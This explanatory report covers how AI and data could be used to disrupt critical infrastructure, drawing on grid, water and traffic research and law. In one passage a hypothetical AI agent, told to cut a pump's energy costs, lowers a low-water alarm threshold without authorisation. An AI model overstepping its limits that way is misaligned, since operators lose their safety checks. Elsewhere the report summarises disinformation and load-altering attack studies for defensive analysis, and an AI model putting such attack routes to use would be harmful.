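# Safeguards on data and control systems to stop AI being used to disrupt critical infrastructure

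## How infrastructure is controlled, and where AI and data come in

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, transport and communications. Under the European Union's directive on the resilience of critical entities, an asset, network or facility is critical if an essential service needs it, and a service is essential if it is crucial to vital social functions, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. Under the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection*, the term covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. In practice, the two definitions cover much the same things. The US government counts sixteen sectors, from dams to financial services, and private companies own and run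 many of the facilities.

The sectors also depend on one another, and most of all on electricity. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example in which a grid company loses the microwave link it uses to supervise its transmission equipment. A large generator goes offline as a result, and the imbalance causes a widespread blackout. The water plants, sewage systems and pipelines that run on grid power then stop too.

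Operational technology (OT) does most of the minute-to-minute work in these sectors. It consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. The US Environmental Protection Agency explains in *Assessing if a Water & Wastewater System has Operational Technology* (2024) that OT at a waterworks may run everything from the intake of raw water to storage and distribution. The basic unit of OT is the control loop, which can involve as little as a single pump.

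### One pump at a waterworks

*HyPLC* (Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer, 2019) describes the first stage of a water-treatment testbed. Raw water flows through a valve into a tank. A pump then moves it through a second valve into another tank for chemical treatment.

The loop starts with sensors, which measure the water level in both tanks and the flow at the pump. They send the readings to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and commands pumps, valves, switches or signals. The PLC repeatedly runs one short program that takes in the readings, applies its rules and sets its outputs. In the simplified version that Garcia and his co-authors print, it does this once a second. One rule starts the pump and opens the second valve when the second tank is low. Another stops the pump and closes that valve if the first tank is nearly empty, if too little water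 is flowing, or if the second tank is full. The stopping rule comes last in the program, so it overrides the starting rule when the two conflict, which keeps the pump from running dry.

The output is an electrical signal that starts the motor. Water moves, the levels change, and a second later the sensors report the new levels, all without human action.

The operator works at a screen called a human-machine interface, which displays levels, alarms and the state of the pump. It also lets the operator change the set points, the target values the controller works to. Where pumps and tanks are spread across a county, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers the readings in one control room. NIST describes a control centre that polls its remote sites every few seconds or once a minute and sends them new set points when needed, while the programmable logic controller (PLC)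 at each site keeps running its own control loop. The operator therefore mostly supervises equipment that is already running automatically, and sees the plant only as the screen shows it.

The testbed's PLC acts at set points slightly inside the true safety limits, so a valve has time to close before a tank overflows. These set points are two numbers in the controller's memory. If someone changes them, the PLC will follow the new values just as reliably, because this program doesn't check whether they are safe.

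For dangerous processes, engineers add a safety system that is separate from the normal controls and brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. It has its own sensors, logic, and switches or valves. Engineers used to keep it physically apart from everything else. According to NIST, some newer designs let it communicate with the ordinary controls, which is convenient but gives up some of the separation that made it trustworthy. Safety systems are typical of refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants, but a small waterworks may well have nothing so elaborate.

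### Why office habits fail here

A company can fix a flaw in its email server by installing an update and restarting the machine, with a few minutes of downtime, but almost none of this applies to operational technology (OT).

One reason is the age of the equipment. NIST estimates that typical office equipment lasts three to five years and OT ten to fifteen, sometimes longer. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (Krause, Ernst and colleagues, 2021) describes grid devices that manufacturers design for several decades of use and that operators often neither update nor replace. The most widely used protocols for exchanging commands between grid devices are more than twenty years old and have no built-in way to check who sent a message. Many of the devices lack the computing power to run such checks even if they were added.

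A treatment plant runs continuously, so its owner has to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead to install an update. Both the vendor and the plant also need to test the update thoroughly first. As a result, a known flaw can stay open for a long time without anyone being negligent.

Failures at a plant can have physical consequences, so human safety comes first and the process second, whereas an office protects its data first and can tolerate some downtime. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. Locking a login screen after three wrong passwords is sensible for a payroll system, but it is a hazard on a console that an operator needs to stop a pump in an emergency.

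For a long time, isolation made up for these weaknesses. Control networks ran on their own cables and used unusual protocols, and outsiders could not reach them. Utilities have since connected these networks to business systems, vendors and cloud services for good commercial reasons, but much of the old equipment is still in place. EPA reminds water utilities that even a system with no internet connection may be vulnerable to a cyber incident.

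### Three kinds of data

Discussions of "infrastructure data" tend to run together things that give their holder quite different powers.

Data on movement and consumption records where vehicles and phones travel, and how much electricity or water a household uses and when. Someone with enough of this data can forecast when a road will fill or demand will peak, and can work out which people to reach to shift that pattern, but the data alone does not let them operate equipment such as valves. Australia's cybersecurity agency, ASD's ACSC, counts metering data for electricity, gas and water as personal information that utilities need to protect (*Principles of operational technology cyber security*).

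Data on layout and weak points describe the network itself and include wiring and network diagrams, equipment lists, control logic and safety assessments. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC, gives the example of knowing that a certain address in a control system stands for a circuit breaker. An intruder who knows this can predict what a command will do, and can develop and test an attack long before making it. The agency expects such information to stay unchanged for five years and perhaps for twenty or more, so a leak could stay useful to attackers for that long. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2025), in guidance written with partner agencies from six other countries, also warns that documents that are harmless individually can support an attack when combined.

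Live readings are real-time measurements of pressure, voltage, flow and temperature. Anyone who has them can judge how close a process is to its limits and whether a command has worked. Operators need them to run the plant, which makes access to them hard to restrict. Most lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may retain them in statistical form long afterwards, according to joint guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC.

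These categories overlap. A grid company uses a smart meter's output as a live reading, but anyone else with the same data could use it to learn about a household's evening routine.

### Two routes to disruption

A person who wants to stop a network from working can act on its users or on its machines.

An attacker can disrupt infrastructure by changing what users do, without touching the control systems. A false notice of a closed bridge could send thousands of drivers down the same side road. A false offer of cheap electricity could lead many households to switch on appliances at the same hour. The network can then fail from overload even though all its equipment is working as designed.

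Sudden changes in generation or consumption can disrupt an electricity grid because its alternating current keeps a steady frequency, 50 or 60 cycles a second, only while the two match. Power companies hold reserves to correct a mismatch, but the reserves take time to act. Krause and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls a comparatively small share of generation or consumption could exploit that delay and set off a cascade of failures. They consider attackers who take over devices, such as household solar installations. Persuading people to change their electricity use could affect the frequency in the same way, because the frequency depends only on the size and timing of the change. It is uncertain whether enough people would act on a message at the right moment, and researchers have run experiments on drivers and electricity users to find out.

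In the control route, an attacker gives harmful commands to the control systems. At the waterworks, the attacker could order the pump to stop, change a set point, or falsify a reading that tricks the operator into doing the damage. This requires access to the control network and usually knowledge of what the commands will do.

Each route needs its own defences. Segmentation, which divides a network into zones so that access to one does not give access to the others, can block a harmful command but cannot stop a false message from reaching drivers' phones. Restricting location data makes drivers harder to misdirect, but a badly protected PLC remains just as exposed.

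### Ukraine, 2015

Attackers used control systems to disrupt infrastructure before capable AI existed. On 23 December 2015 they cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. The official US account, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, describes several people operating the companies' circuit breakers remotely. The attacks on the three companies began within thirty minutes of each other. The companies believed the intruders had obtained genuine login credentials beforehand. The intruders also disabled equipment that staff needed to restore service. In 2021 the US government attributed the operation to Russian state actors.

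That account rests mainly on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, because the American team could not examine the technical evidence directly. According to Krause and colleagues, the attackers entered through the office network and moved from there to the control network. They spent about six months on reconnaissance without being detected, according to *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, the law firm Hunton's summary of an investigation by a North American grid-security centre and the SANS training institute. Power came back after several hours.

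The attackers needed half a year of study and a coordinated team to cause an outage of a few hours. Much of that effort went into learning an unfamiliar system, which is the sort of work AI might shorten. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 bear on how far it already does so.

### Three roles for AI

AI can be an attacker's tool, a component of the operator's own system, or an agent that exceeds its instructions. Each of these can cause a waterworks pump to fail, but for different reasons.

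A person who already intends harm can use AI to gain skill, speed or scale. AI might help an intruder make sense of stolen control diagrams, or help a campaign write messages and aim them at the people most likely to act on them.

When AI is a component of an operator's own system, it can cause disruption without anyone intending harm. For example, if a model underestimates water demand on a hot weekend and the pump follows its forecast, the tank runs low. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive models are mostly used close to the machinery, where they detect failing equipment or advise operators. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are mostly used in business offices, and the agencies say they almost certainly should not make safety decisions. Models can lose accuracy as a plant changes, and they can produce plausible but false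 readings. They can also be targets for intruders, who can manipulate them. The agencies are most wary of AI that directly adjusts a process, because problems can escalate before an operator notices.

Infrastructure increasingly relies on AI components. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid and keeping transport safe. They expect it to gradually displace human workers, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene. They compare a model failure at a bank, where a customer gets a needless fraud alert, with one at a utility, which may cut off power and water.

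An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Suppose a waterworks asks one to cut the pump's electricity bill and lets it change set points. Low-water alarms keep interrupting its schedule, so it lowers the alarm threshold. The agent has pursued its assigned goal by taking a step that nobody authorised. There is no attacker, and the software has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. A firewall against outsiders would not have stopped the agent, because the waterworks had given it the access it used.

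### Where the main barrier belongs

Four views follow on what to protect first:

- **The data.** Without records of movement and consumption, or plans of the network, an attacker has trouble predicting what either users or machines will do.
- **The control systems.** If no outside connection can deliver a harmful command, it matters less who knows what or which model they use. NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written with agencies from six other countries, belongs to this line of work.
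- **The AI used in operations.** Utilities will adopt it anyway, so the barrier should consist of conditions on its use, such as human approval, tight permissions and a way back to manual control.
- **The most capable models.** Restricting who can use them would protect every utility at once, including those that can afford little protection of their own.

Governments already combine these safeguards. ASD's ACSC tells operators to guard their engineering data and segment their networks, and it co-wrote the guidance on AI in operations. The disagreement is mainly over priority, which matters when a small water utility has money for only one of them in a given year.

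## How steering drivers and electricity users can disrupt a network

How much a city or utility should spend on guarding its data depends partly on how much damage someone could do by influencing how people use its network. Engineers don't build roads and power lines to serve every possible user at once, because people travel and cook at different times and for unrelated reasons, which keeps total use fairly predictable. A message that leads many people to do the same thing at the same moment can push use above what the network was built to carry.

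### Why small choices add up

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel each morning between two towns connected by two identical roads. On a road with n drivers, the trip takes 10 + n/100 minutes. When 500 drivers use each road, each trip takes 15 minutes, and the drivers spend a total of 15,000 minutes travelling.

Now a false alert reports an accident on one road, and 300 of its 500 drivers switch to the other. The 200 who stay take 12 minutes, while the 800 on the other road take 18. Total travel time is 200 × 12 + 800 × 18 = 16,800 minutes, 12 percent more than before. If only 150 drivers switch, the trips take 13.5 and 16.5 minutes, and the total rises by 3 percent to 15,450.

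If m drivers switch, total travel time rises by m²/50 minutes, because each one joins a more crowded road than the last and slows down more people. Half as many switchers therefore add only a quarter as much time. This means the disruption depends heavily on the follow-through rate, the share of people who receive a message and act on it. If all 500 drivers on the first road received the alert, the rate was 60 percent when 300 switched and 30 percent when 150 did. The drivers who ignored the alert also arrived sooner than usual, which gives everyone a reason to ignore the next one.

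On real roads, delay grows faster than traffic as a road fills up. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Eghtesad, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a common formula for travel time, t × (1 + b(n/c)^p), where t is the time on an empty road, n is the number of vehicles, c is the road's capacity, and b and p are constants. Planners often set p to 4, so doubling the traffic multiplies the extra delay by sixteen. Three hundred diverted drivers would hardly matter at night but could cause a serious jam at rush hour.

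Power lines fail more abruptly. Customers notice nothing while the load on a line stays under its limit. If the load exceeds the limit, a protective switch disconnects the line before it overheats, and everyone who depends on it loses power.

### A false accident report in Chicago

In *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021) investigated how badly false traffic information could jam a real city. They recruited 3,301 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them a text message about an accident. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to take another route, and 89 percent answered 6 or higher. Of another 1,000 people who saw a picture of a road-closure sign, 97 percent answered 6 or higher. A message about a one-day sale, which would draw drivers towards one place, was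 less persuasive, with 50 percent of 1,000 people answering 6 or higher.

These answers record what participants said they would do, and nobody observed how they actually drove. Participants weren't late for work and had no navigation app to contradict the message, as real drivers might. Waniek and his co-authors accept that people may overstate their willingness, so they simulated a wide range of follow-through rates.

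The researchers simulated one day of more than five million trips on Chicago's streets, second by second. The average simulated trip took 22.6 minutes, close to the 23.2 minutes derived from a national survey of drivers. They then assumed that false reports covered ten stretches of street for 24 hours, and ran each case 100 times.

About 1,100 trips took at least an hour longer when 25 percent of drivers followed the false reports, and about 29,300 did when 75 percent followed them. Tripling the share of drivers who followed the reports produced about 27 times as many severe delays, an even steeper rise than in the two-road example. Still, 29,300 is less than 0.6 percent of the day's trips, so most of the city would keep moving.

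At a follow-through rate of 50 percent, 9.3 percent of drivers had a longer trip and 7.3 percent had a shorter one. Closing a street can sometimes speed up traffic elsewhere, an effect known as Braess's paradox. When the researchers placed the false reports at random, the two shares were almost equal, at about 5.5 percent each. An attacker therefore needs some understanding of the network to do much harm. In the simulation, a simple rule applied to the street map was enough, without any records of where people drive. This matters for the case for restricting such records.

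Waniek and colleagues also proved that finding the most damaging set of streets is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time as the network grows. A related problem, finding the fewest false reports that would cause a given level of disruption, is hard even to approximate closely. The researchers conclude that an attacker would have to settle for an attack less damaging than the worst possible one.

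That proof offers limited comfort, because the simple rule in the simulation was also less than optimal and still produced the 29,300 severe delays. The proof also concerns the hardest possible networks and doesn't show how hard the problem is for any particular city. To help defenders assess the risk, Eghtesad and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to approximate worst-case false traffic data on a small benchmark network based on Sioux Falls. They assumed an attacker who can see every trip, which few real attackers could.

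The Chicago simulation probably overstates the delays, at least as long as the navigation data is sound. Its drivers take the shortest route by distance and don't react to jams, while real drivers with live navigation would spread out over other streets. A field experiment would show whether the delays are overstated, but the researchers point out that deceiving so many drivers would raise ethical and safety problems.

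### A false discount in London

The same five researchers had earlier considered a fake message that offers households half-price electricity from 8 to 10 in the evening (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020, *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid*). If enough people save their laundry and car charging for those hours, they add to demand when the local lines are already busiest.

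The researchers asked 5,124 people how likely they were to change their electricity use and to forward the message to friends. Some participants saw a message from a stranger and others saw one from a friend, and some versions required clicking a link to claim the discount. Leaving out the link always raised the follow-through rate, perhaps because a message without one looks less like a scam.

To estimate how far the message would spread, the researchers built artificial social networks of one million people and gave each person the answers of a randomly chosen participant. Each recipient considered forwarding the message to between one and three friends, and the model stopped after that step. They chose this limit to be cautious, because earlier research showed that most online messages go no further.

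The researchers then converted answers on a 0-to-10 scale into probabilities of acting. Someone who answered 5 had a 50 percent chance of acting under the most generous conversion, 25 percent under a stricter one and 12.5 percent under the strictest. If the attacker first reached 30 percent of the population, between 9.4 and 26.8 percent of all residents followed through, depending on the conversion and on how the message spread.

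Raman and colleagues fed these rates into a model of London's local power lines in which 15 percent of households had an electric car and each line could carry only 10 percent more than its normal peak. In the model, 5.6 percent of residents lost power at the lowest rate and all of them did at the highest. The results vary this much mainly because nobody has measured how people would respond to such a message.

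Electric cars matter because charging one uses a lot of power and can easily be delayed by a few hours. In the model, the grid became more vulnerable as electric car ownership rose to 20 percent of households. Beyond that point it became less vulnerable, because the model assumes that the utility enlarges its lines to serve the extra cars.

Spare capacity made more difference than anything else. When 20 percent of households owned electric cars and 17 percent of residents acted on the message, 35.4 percent of residents lost power if lines had 10 percent spare capacity. That fell to 5.9 percent with 15 percent spare capacity and 1.4 percent with 20 percent. If the utility had built ahead for five years' growth in electric cars, fewer than a fifth of residents would lose power even if everyone acted on the message. The whole local grid could fail if the utility had fallen five years behind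 and 5 percent of residents acted on it.

The full blackout therefore occurred in a model of a heavily loaded grid with little spare capacity anywhere. The model only approximates London's grid, because the real network's details are not public and the researchers reconstructed it from street maps. They also left out any response by the utility. They think more generation wouldn't help, because the lines are the bottleneck, and that a utility forced to cut off some customers would probably cut off homes before businesses and hospitals. They think the authorities might be able to broadcast a warning before the evening peak. However, an attacker who could reach enough people directly could wait until a few minutes before the peak to contact them, leaving little time for a warning.

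### When drivers stop believing the app

Each simulation covers a single deception. Drivers who lose half an hour to a false alert will probably be slower to believe the next one. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (Ka and Ukkusuri, 2026) models how this distrust affects an attack that lasts for weeks.

In the model, a group of drivers has a level of trust T = α/(α + β), where α is the accumulated evidence that the app is right and β is the accumulated evidence that it is wrong. Both totals shrink by 5 percent a day, so older experience counts for less. A day adds to α if the app's average error for the group is below six minutes, and to β otherwise. For drivers who rely heavily on the app, a bad day adds 0.5 to β, while a good day adds only 0.1 to α, because people lose trust faster than they regain it.

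After a long run of accurate guidance, α is 2, β is zero and T is 1. T falls to 0.79 after one bad day, 0.65 after a second and 0.55 after a third. The weight these drivers give the app rather than their own experience is 0.7 × T, so it falls from 70 percent to 38 percent in three days.

Ka and Ukkusuri then had the app understate travel times on certain routes for 50 days, which lured drivers onto those routes. They ran the test twice on the Sioux Falls network, once with trust held fixed and once with trust allowed to fall.

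| Understatement of travel time | Extra total travel time, fixed trust | Extra total travel time, changing trust |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 6.2 percent | 6.0 percent |
| 70 percent | 31.6 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 100 percent | 65.3 percent | 5.6 percent |

Drivers did not notice mild deception because the errors stayed within their tolerance, so their trust never fell and the damage continued for as long as the attack did. At an understatement of 70 percent, they soon stopped relying on the app, and the attack did about 91 percent less damage than it would have done with fixed trust. The switch between these two outcomes came at an understatement of about 50 percent. A larger network based on Anaheim showed the same pattern, with a reduction in damage of about 85 percent for strong deception.

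But distrust takes days to build, so it offers little protection against an attacker who wants to disrupt traffic on one particular morning. In the most extreme case, total travel time peaked at 54 percent above normal before trust collapsed. Traffic returned to normal as soon as the attack ended, but trust took about 77 days to recover. During those weeks, drivers would have given less weight to genuine warnings.

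Connected vehicles, which receive routes over a data link, make the network more vulnerable. In the model, their guidance has a weight of up to 90 percent, and they respond to any difference in displayed travel time, whereas other drivers treat routes within a few minutes of the best as equally good. With fixed trust and a 70 percent understatement, the extra travel time rose from 29 percent with no connected vehicles to 66.5 percent when all vehicles were connected. In a simplified two-road version, the damage from a small attack grows with the square of the drivers' average compliance, much as in the example of the two towns.

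When trust could fall, connected vehicles did little harm even at 100 percent of traffic. This result assumes that vehicles stop following bad directions once trust falls, which may not be true of real fleets. A commuter can switch off the app, but a driverless car will keep following its routing server unless its manufacturer has built in a check or someone intervenes. Without such a check, the fixed-trust figures are probably the better guide. Ka and Ukkusuri call their trust settings illustrative and didn't estimate them from real drivers, so the contrast between mild and strong deception matters more than the exact percentages.

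### Switching the appliances directly

An attacker who can control appliances doesn't need to persuade their owners. In a load-altering attack, they hijack many internet-connected devices, such as water heaters and car chargers, and switch them on or off together to unbalance a power grid. Because every hijacked device responds to the command, the number of hijacked devices limits the damage.

Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) explain in *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* that a sudden rise in demand slows generators and lowers the grid's frequency. If the frequency drops far enough, protective relays disconnect the generators, causing a widespread blackout within seconds. After a smaller drop, the generators automatically raise their output and the frequency steadies, but the extra power may overload some lines. When these disconnect, their load moves to other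 lines, which may also fail. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan's group simulated several attacks of this kind on models of real grids and found that they caused local outages and, in the worst cases, large-scale blackouts.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* with simulations that included the grid's protective equipment. Operators normally run a grid so that it can lose any one line or generator without further failures. If the frequency still falls too far, relays cut off some customers so that the rest keep their power. Goodridge, Zocca and Lakshminarayana (2023) note in *Analysis of Cascading Failures Due to Dynamic Load-Altering Attacks* that the first study of such cascades left out both protections and so significantly overestimated how far failures would spread. In their own simulations, attacks that set off cascades were so rare that the researchers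 needed a special sampling method to find enough to study.

The reply is persuasive about full blackouts but doesn't rule out smaller disruptions. Lakshminarayana, Adhikari and Maple (2020), in *Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, point out that an attack could still split a grid into separate parts or force the relays to cut customers off. These controlled cuts protect the grid but leave the affected customers without power.

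The protections also have limits. *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) describes more sophisticated attacks by someone who knows the grid and its current state, which is one reason to guard grid plans and live readings. Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues (2025) observe in *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* that many protections depend on a communication network, so problems with that network could weaken them just when the grid needs them.

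Disrupting a power grid this way would still be a large task. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) examines attacks that delay control signals to household equipment. A single device could not exceed the grid's reserves, and serious harm would require many devices and a grid already under strain. Operators can also protect the grid by accepting higher operating costs. On a standard test grid, Soltan and colleagues found settings that kept every line within its limits after demand shifted by 8 percent. One method raised operating costs by at most 6 percent and another by at most 2 percent.

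These findings can be reconciled with London's simulated blackout because the studies cover different parts of the grid. The protection studies concern the high-voltage grid, where power can usually take another path if a line trips. Raman and colleagues modelled local lines that branch like a tree, so when one trips, every home beyond it loses power. A fake discount could plausibly overload such lines in a few districts without endangering the national grid.

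No load-altering attack has been publicly confirmed to have caused a blackout. Route Fifty (2019) reported that an official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory called the likelihood low but said it could rise. The number of large appliances connected to the internet has grown since then, so an attacker could potentially use more of them.

### What has happened outside simulations

Researchers have fooled real navigation apps. In *Exploiting Social Navigation*, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2014) used fake users to create a false traffic jam on Waze, which builds its traffic map from its users' phones. The app then recommended a four-minute route instead of the usual three-minute one. The researchers confined the test to a university campus in Haifa to limit the effect on other drivers. Eghtesad and colleagues describe a separate demonstration in which Simon Weckert used 99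 smartphones to make Google Maps mark a street as heavily congested.

Ka and Ukkusuri list later tests with similar results on both apps. They also cite a 2025 estimate by Söderhäll and colleagues that average travel time could rise by about 20 percent if 3 percent of users were fake. The demonstrations show that false data can change what an app displays and recommends. Nobody has measured how many drivers would change course as a result, or how traffic across a city would respond.

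Ben Sinai and colleagues proposed that apps check each user's phone number and reported position with the mobile network. This would make fake users much more expensive to run, but it would also give app owners more reliable location data about real users. A city that wants less location data in circulation would have to weigh that drawback against the protection from fake users.

Fleets of driverless taxis have blocked roads after malfunctioning, with no known attacker involved. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some on elevated roads. According to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu, at least 100 robotaxis stopped, and police reported no injuries. According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report, the stoppage caused serious jams and several rear-end collisions, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated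 road for almost two hours.

According to the same report, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's servers and stopped where they were as a precaution. Officials have not confirmed this. The Wuhan police made a preliminary finding of system failure, and Baidu had not published a specific cause by September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) appeared. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months.

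San Francisco has had similar but smaller disruptions. According to FintecDaily, Waymo's driverless cars stopped in December 2025 when a power cut disabled the traffic lights, so a failure in the electricity network spread to the roads. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some of the company's cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic on 4 July 2026.

A hundred stopped cars are far fewer than the cars rerouted in the Chicago simulation, but each one blocks a lane, while a diverted driver only adds one car to another street. Stopping is a sensible response when one car's software can't resolve a situation, but it becomes dangerous when the same software stops a whole fleet at once, because the cars no longer act independently, as drivers are usually assumed to. 凤凰网 reports that a draft Chinese standard from June 2026 would require automated cars to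 use their own onboard systems to handle a lost connection.

An intruder with access to a fleet's servers might cause such a stoppage deliberately. Neither better traffic signals nor more sceptical drivers would prevent that, so the fleet's operator would bear much of the responsibility.

### What current AI adds

Forecasting how people move around a city used to require a long record from that city. Researchers now train mobility models on data from several cities and apply them to others with little local data. Keeping its records private therefore protects a city less than before. In the traffic simulations, though, attackers caused considerable disruption with just a street map, so better forecasts would probably help them mainly with timing. An attacker could use a forecast to find out when a road will be close to capacity and a modest diversion would do the most damage.

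AI has also become better at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is stronger evidence than the Chicago and London surveys because it records what people did. However, it does not show that AI can get a driver to leave a familiar route at a particular minute.

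Slow, hidden influence looks much less useful to an attacker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

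To disrupt a network by steering its users, an attacker must get thousands of them to each take one action within about an hour. An AI system could hold that many conversations at once, but the attacker would first have to get all those people to start talking. A false traffic alert avoids this problem because drivers routinely follow alerts and need little persuading. Stricter checks on who can send messages in a utility's name, and on the data that navigation apps accept, would therefore probably protect roads and grids from this kind of attack better than limits on how persuasive an AI model may be.

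## The case for limiting access to movement and infrastructure data

Those who favor limiting access to data as the main safeguard want to stop attackers during preparation, which takes months for an attack like the one in Ukraine. AI could shorten that preparation, but only if it has records to work from. Checks on messages and traffic feeds apply later, once an attacker already has a plan.

### Why start with the data

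Licata (2026), a former official who helped run the Justice Department's programme on bulk data, makes the most forceful case for limiting access to movement data in *Closing the Front Door*, though the argument concerns soldiers rather than infrastructure. In April 2026, US Central Command confirmed that it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch American personnel in the Persian Gulf. Getting such data does not require hacking. In 2023, researchers at Duke University posed as foreign buyers and legally bought records on nearly 30,000 service members for between 12 and 32 cents each.

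Licata argues that the combined dataset is the danger because cross-referenced records reveal patterns that no single file contains. The argument applies fairly well to infrastructure, since records that show where soldiers gather can also show when a bridge is crowded and which phones cross it every morning.

Security agencies make a similar argument about plant data. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight partner agencies, warns that attackers can use centralised operational data to cause more targeted physical effects. A utility using AI to predict generator failures has to bring together sensor readings and maintenance records, which creates a collection that an intruder would want.

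Privacy regulators restrict much of the data that could be used to disrupt infrastructure, though their aim is to protect people's rights. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of European data protection authorities, warns that people are easiest to identify from detailed records about individuals. A month of one phone's positions is such a record, and it would also help an attacker choose which drivers to send a false alert.

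Leaks of this kind are also hard to repair. A company can quickly replace a stolen password, but it cannot move its substations, and most commuters will keep driving the same route to work.

### European law on location data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies and public bodies that handle personal data in the EU, and to many outside it that serve or monitor people there. It lists location data among the things that can identify a person. Anyone who processes this data needs a legal ground, such as consent. They must collect no more than their purpose requires and generally cannot reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. The older ePrivacy Directive is stricter with phone networks, which may use subscribers' location data for extra services only with consent or after anonymizing it. National security work falls outside both laws, and a separate law covers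 police use of personal data.

Enforcement can be slow. Norway applies the GDPR although it isn't an EU member, and in October 2026 its regulator fined the advertising company Xandr 8.6 million euros for unlawfully processing personal data. The case concerned advertising auctions in Grindr, a location-based dating app. It began with a complaint in 2020, according to Europrivacy.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so its scope depends on what counts as anonymous. The EDPB proposes testing whether anyone could isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about that person from it. Data is safely anonymous if none of these is possible and needs further analysis if any of them is.

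The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that whether data counts as personal can also depend on who holds it. A phone company that can match a trace to a subscriber holds personal data, but a university that receives an extract and has no realistic way to identify anyone in it may not. The test is stricter for publication because the publisher has to consider everyone who might read the data. The EDPB cites a court case about a press release in which the relevant readers included investigative journalists, who are better than most people at identifying someone.

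These rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the position that member states agreed on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. The European Parliament still had no position four days after that agreement (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), so the amendments are not yet law.

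An hourly count of vehicles on a bridge could help someone time a false alert. Neither the current GDPR nor the Council's version would restrict the count's owner from publishing or selling it, because it identifies nobody.

### The US rule on bulk data

The US Justice Department's rule *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) takes account of a dataset's size. It restricts deals that would give China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data.

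The rule applies to American people and companies. According to a Justice Department summary, the buyers it targets include the six governments, companies based in those countries, foreign companies in which they own at least half, and foreigners who mainly live there. It covers precise location data once a deal involves more than 1,000 US devices, counted over twelve months, and any amount of location data for listed areas around government sites.

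Above those thresholds, an American data broker may not sell to such a buyer. Contracts with suppliers, employees and active investors remain legal if the American company meets security requirements such as access controls and encryption. If a broker sells to any other foreign buyer, the contract must bar the buyer from passing the data on to the six countries.

Unlike the GDPR, the rule applies even to anonymised data. This suits infrastructure better, because movement patterns are useful even without names. In 2019, the New York Times analysed more than 50 billion supposedly anonymous location records from 12 million Americans. Its reporters used the records to track a senior defence official home from the Pentagon, as Licata recounts.

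But the exemptions leave large gaps for infrastructure. The rule excludes data that is already lawfully public, official government business, ordinary telecommunications services and many financial transactions. It also excludes data that does not relate to individuals, so it doesn't restrict the sale of a wiring diagram or a pump's control logic. Household electricity readings are not among its six kinds of sensitive data, although a file of readings might qualify if it also linked names to device identifiers for more than 100,000 people. The rule also doesn't cover buyers inside the United States who have no link to the six countries.

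The rule's practical effect is unclear. According to the Justice Department's *Data Security* page, it took effect on 8 April 2025, and the department updated its answers to common questions that September. Licata, who helped build the programme and naturally wants it to survive, says it has been largely inert since the department issued its first guidance in April 2025. The administration's 2027 budget request includes no money for the programme, although the department had estimated that it needs about $15 million a year.

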